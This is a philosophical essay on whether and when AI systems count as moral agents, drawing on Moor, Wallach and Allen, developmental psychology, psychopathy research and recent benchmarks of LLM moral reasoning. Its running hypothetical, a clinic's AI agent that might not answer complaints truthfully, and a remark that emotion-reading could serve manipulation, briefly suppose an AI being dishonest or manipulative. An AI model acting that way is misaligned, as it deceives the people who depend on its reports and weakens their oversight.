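A threshold chosen for a purpose therefore need not be arbitrary. If we call something a moral agent in order to hold it to account, the minimum might be the ability to understand a complaint, answer it truthfully and act differently afterwards. The thermostat can do none of these things, the administrator can do all of them, and the clinic's agent can answer a complaint, but perhaps not truthfully.

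### Two ladders

Several writers have tried to describe the steps between a simple device and a person. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- *Ethical-impact agents* do good or harm, whether or not anybody intended it. A computerised watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have safety or security built into their design. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount and often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day.
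- *Explicit ethical agents* can handle ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict.
- *Full ethical agents* also have the features we usually attribute to ourselves, such as intentionality, consciousness and free will.

An ordinary thermostat is an ethical-impact agent, since it can keep a frail man warm. If its maker adds a minimum temperature so that he can't freeze by setting the dial too low, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. The boot loader would become one too if it were designed not to start a system that somebody had tampered with.

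Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use two dimensions instead. According to a profile of Wallach in Yale Scientific, *autonomy* is what a machine has the power to do, and *ethical sensitivity* depends on what information it can use to decide. A hammer has neither. In the profile, a thermostat has sensitivity to temperature and the autonomy to turn on a furnace or a fan. But temperature isn't a value. A room at 12 degrees is dangerous for the frail man, and nothing in the thermostat represents that danger.

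The two dimensions can come apart. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little sensitivity to values, while a program that teaches medical ethics may be the other way round. Here is one way to place the running cases on both schemes:

| Case | Moor's kind | Autonomy | Sensitivity to values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Ethical-impact | Low | None |
| Boot loader | Ethical-impact | Low | None |
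| Scheduler | Ethical-impact | Moderate | None (it is fair only to programs) |
| Chess program that searches | Ethical-impact, barely | Low | None |
| Table of stored chess moves | Ethical-impact, barely | Low | None |
| The clinic's AI agent | Explicit, perhaps | High | Some |
| The administrator | Full | High | High |

Both schemes rank the two chess players equally, because neither scheme has a level for working out the consequences of each option. A system could rank high on either scheme without making a choice in McCarthy's sense. For example, an enormous table of stored answers to ethical problems might look like an explicit ethical agent.

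Moor says that an explicit agent acts *from* ethics and not merely according to it, but he also defines it as a system that has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. This puts an agent that understands why privacy matters on the same step as one that imitates somebody who does. The final step, to full agency, adds intentionality, consciousness and free will all at once, so we can't use it to judge a machine that has only one of them.

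Wallach and Allen draw a boundary between operational and functional morality. With *operational morality*, the moral significance of what a machine does lies entirely in the people who design and use it. If the designers of a care robot foresee that a patient may refuse her medicine, they can program the response. With *functional morality*, the machine makes moral judgments without direct instructions. This becomes necessary when designers can no longer predict every situation, but unpredictable behavior doesn't show that a machine can make moral judgments. A boot loader that used radioactive decay to select what to start would be unpredictable, but it wouldn't understand what was at stake.

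In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) rejects the lower steps, arguing that "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. This seems right for thermostats and watches. Calling a watch an ethical agent because it makes someone punctual describes the watch's effects, and a snowstorm also has effects. But the clinic's agent compares options and responds to some moral reasons. Anyone who denies that it is an agent of any kind has to say which missing ability disqualifies it, which raises the question of whether that ability comes in degrees.

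### Children, psychopaths and monkeys

Some living beings also fall between the thermostat and the administrator, and we have more experience of judging them.

The law has to set a minimum age for criminal charges, which is 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany. Children presumably develop a conscience at about the same age in England and Scotland, but the countries disagree partly about how a trial would affect a child and what else could be done to help.

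German law also shows that a fixed threshold can work alongside an individual assessment. From 14 to 17, a young person is criminally responsible only if they were mature enough at the time to see that the act was wrong and to behave accordingly. This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that someone be able to recognise reasons and act on them, although the law applies it only to people who are at least 14.

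Children understand part of morality well before the age of 10. Psychologists distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Adults generally think that a head teacher's permission would make it fine to wear pyjamas but not to hit someone. In 1981, the psychologist Judith Smetana reported that children at nursery school already drew a similar distinction. They were more likely to say that hitting would still be wrong without a rule against it than to say so about breaches of convention.

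That doesn't make a four-year-old a moral agent in every respect. Rawls holds that a young child has no concept of justification and follows his parents' rules largely because he loves and trusts them. Children also tend to neglect motives and intentions when they judge an action, because they aren't yet good at working out what other people believe and feel. So a girl may know it is wrong to hit her brother, yet blame him as much for hitting her by accident as for hitting her on purpose.

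We tend to respond to a child according to what is at stake for her. When she is four, her mother may tell her off, partly to teach her, but nobody would consider sending her to prison. There might be no good answer to the question of when she became responsible unless we say for what and to whom.

Psychopaths raise a different difficulty, because most of them are adults with ordinary intelligence. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions. They tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl reduced this incentive by telling offenders how many acts on a list most people consider morally wrong and asking them to identify those acts. Offenders with high psychopathy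 scores did about as well as the others.

If that result is right, many psychopaths know which acts are wrong but care less than other people do. They would then meet a threshold based on knowledge, but might not meet one based on caring. Rawls similarly points out that moral people and manipulators both need the ability to see things from someone else's position. A test of how well a system reads feelings therefore can't distinguish a kind system from a manipulative one.

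Animals may have the motive but lack the knowledge. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most avoided that chain even though they got less food, and one stopped pulling for 12 days. In his 2012 book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals act for moral reasons. A monkey that stops pulling out of concern for another monkey is responding to that monkey's suffering, which really is bad. Rowlands calls such an animal a moral *subject* but not a moral *agent*, because it isn't responsible for what it does and can't properly be praised or blamed for it.

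Even if the monkeys just wanted the other monkey's distress to stop because they found it unpleasant, that wouldn't necessarily mean they were only helping themselves. People who help others are often upset by suffering too, and we don't usually conclude that they are acting only for themselves. A better test would be whether a monkey would also help when it could more easily get away from the noise.

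These cases are evidence against any single scale of moral decision-making. The monkey may care about another's pain but can't explain why causing it is wrong, while the psychopath can explain this but may not care. A four-year-old does a little of both. The clinic's agent writes better explanations than any of them, but nobody knows whether it cares about anything. We could score each of them on every ability, but to rank them we would first have to decide how much each ability counts, which again depends on what we want to know.

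### When a machine gives the better answer

In 2000, Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a "Moral Turing Test". A judge reads what a person and a machine each say about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. But a machine could fail by being noticeably better than the person, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says which answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

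More than twenty years later, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried a version of both in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They gave 286 American adults ten descriptions of bad behaviour, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, each with two short explanations of why it was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one explanation, and the language model GPT-4 had written the other. The participants compared the explanations on ten qualities. They weren't told that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed.

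Participants generally preferred GPT-4. Across ten pairs of explanations, the median participant rated GPT-4 more intelligent three more times than they did the student. The difference was one for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and there was no detectable difference in compassion. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written half of the explanations and asked which ones. They had expected people to do no better than chance, but 80% of the participants were right more than half the time. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because people recognized its explanations by how well they were written.

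The students were taking an introductory philosophy course. The researchers used the best of the students' answers, but a professional ethicist might have been harder to beat. The task was also fairly easy, because almost everyone already agrees that armed robbery is wrong.

Passing even a much harder test of this kind would not establish moral agency. A good ethics textbook contains better moral reasoning than most people usually produce, but we don't hold the book responsible for anything. Unlike a book, the clinic's agent can answer questions about new cases. But its answers might be good without guiding what it does, just as someone can pass an ethics exam and then ignore ethics at work.

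Bad answers don't rule out moral agency either. A man who sincerely argues that robbing tourists is fine would do terribly on the comparative test, yet we blame people like him. The test measures how good a person's moral judgments seem. It doesn't measure moral agency, which is what makes the person open to criticism when those judgments are bad.

Moor argues the opposite by comparing ethics to chess. A computer needs no consciousness or free will to play chess well, only enough information and a good way of processing it, and he suggests that ethics may be similar. I think the analogy holds for giving moral verdicts but not for deserving credit for them. A winning move is equally good whatever produced it, but as Arpaly holds, praise for doing the right thing depends on why someone did it.

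### Competence or imitation

Researchers have recently moved from asking whether models give acceptable answers to asking how models arrive at them. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) describe a "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. For example, a model trained on many discussions of the runaway trolley could reproduce the usual answer. They also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and that people around the world who use the same model will have very different moral views.

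*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of their own. If the clinic's agent can argue equally well for strict privacy and for selling the records, its argument for privacy is weak evidence that it is committed to privacy.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) complain in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests use ready-made cases in which the moral features are already obvious. Their own method also scores whether a model identifies the relevant features, weighs them, gives reasons, reaches a coherent judgment and notices when it needs more information. The clinic's agent would need most of these skills because nobody would tell it that choosing an operating system was a moral problem. It would have to notice that the choice affected the alarm in the maternity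 ward.

A moral judgment that changes for irrelevant reasons would be one sign of imitation. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite an experiment in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) develops a general test that changes details that shouldn't matter and checks whether the model still identifies the same moral features. This avoids the circularity of needing a morally competent judge, often another language model, to mark the answers.

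But stability doesn't prove understanding, since a table of stored answers would be stable if it had the same entry for every version of a case. As with stated preferences, we would also need to test people on the same changes before concluding that models do worse.

Zhu and Lazar think the sceptics have exaggerated. They re-examined MoReBench, a test in which philosophers had written lists of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models had often missed many of these points when they wrote an open-ended answer. Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' own task of writing the list, and then checked how much of the philosophers' content turned up:

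| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in its list | Score for its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (a small model) | 86.2% | 53.5% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were too specific by the test's standard, for example because they were tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote those points and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. After the changes, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Both models were among the 13 whose scores were averaged.

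This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a written dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can weigh it. The small LLaMA model's list did better than Gemini's, which suggests that listing considerations is one of the easier parts of moral reasoning. An administrator could list every consideration relevant to Birch and Cedar and still make a reckless choice. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model may do well on such lists and badly in messier situations, and that their results don't show whether it reaches its judgments for the right kind of reasons.

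Two other papers describe weaknesses that a high average can hide. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agree with people on dilemmas where most people agree with each other, but where people are divided, models rely on a narrower set of values and don't reflect the range of opinion. According to *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), most tests measure whether models have the right priorities, and too few measure whether they can work out what those priorities require in practice. For example, an agent might rank privacy above cost as firmly as the administrator does but not realise that an unpatched server puts privacy at risk.

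### A different line for each job

Abilities like these vary from task to task, so we might stop looking for a single threshold. Moor says ethical competence is "not an all or nothing matter" and suggests judging a robot one area at a time, by comparing its decisions and justifications with those of good human decision-makers. A robot might become competent at distributing aid after a hurricane long before it could be trusted to raise a child. Moor treats whether we should let a robot decide as a separate question, since a woman may want to choose her next meal herself even if a robot is perfectly competent to choose it.

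English law already treats people this way. A man with dementia may be able to decide whether to have a flu jab but not whether to sell his house, so doctors assess his capacity for each decision separately.

The stakes matter too. Suppose we are thinking of handing a decision to the clinic's agent, and *p* is the probability that it is competent to make it. If we gain a benefit when it is competent and suffer a harm when it isn't, we should hand over the decision only if

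*p* > harm / (harm + benefit)

Suppose an agent's job is to send ambulance crews patients' allergy records, and a mistake would do four times as much harm as getting it right would do good. We would need to be at least 80% sure that the agent will get it right. If its job is to decide who gets a donated liver, and the harm is 99 times the benefit, we would need to be at least 99% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same evidence could be enough for one job and not the other. Joshua May, who worked on the roadmap with Haas, uses organ transplants to make a similar point. According to UAB, his university, he and his co-authors think proof of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably on a large scale.

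The objection is that responsibility can't depend on what is convenient for us. Suppose two clinics run identical agents, which expose patient records in the same way, but one clinic has an insurance policy that pays only if the agent counts as a moral agent. It would be absurd to conclude that only that clinic's agent did wrong. A company could also declare its software responsible for a leak whenever it wanted to avoid blame.

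I think this objection succeeds against a threshold for blame that moves with the stakes, but not against a threshold for trust that does. The formula gives how sure we should be before we hand over a decision, not what an agent must be like to deserve blame. When more is at stake, we require more of a machine before we trust it, but in criminal law higher stakes can lower the threshold for blame. Ireland generally doesn't prosecute children under 12, but it makes an exception from the age of 10 for murder, manslaughter and rape.

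The threshold for blame can vary from one domain to another, as long as it follows the agent's abilities. A ten-year-old may understand why hitting someone is wrong but not why a false insurance claim is. If we blame him only for the punch, we do so because of what he understands, not for convenience. Similarly, an agent might understand why patients want privacy but not why giving a liver to the highest bidder would be unfair.

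Our purposes may influence which abilities we require of a moral decision-maker. Someone who thinks blame is for improving future behaviour will care whether the agent can learn from criticism, while someone who thinks it is for making wrongdoers feel guilty will care whether the agent can feel anything. But our purposes don't determine whether the agent has those abilities. In Germany, a thirteen-year-old who plans a robbery can't be convicted, because there is a good reason not to put children his age on trial, but he may still have known exactly what he was doing.
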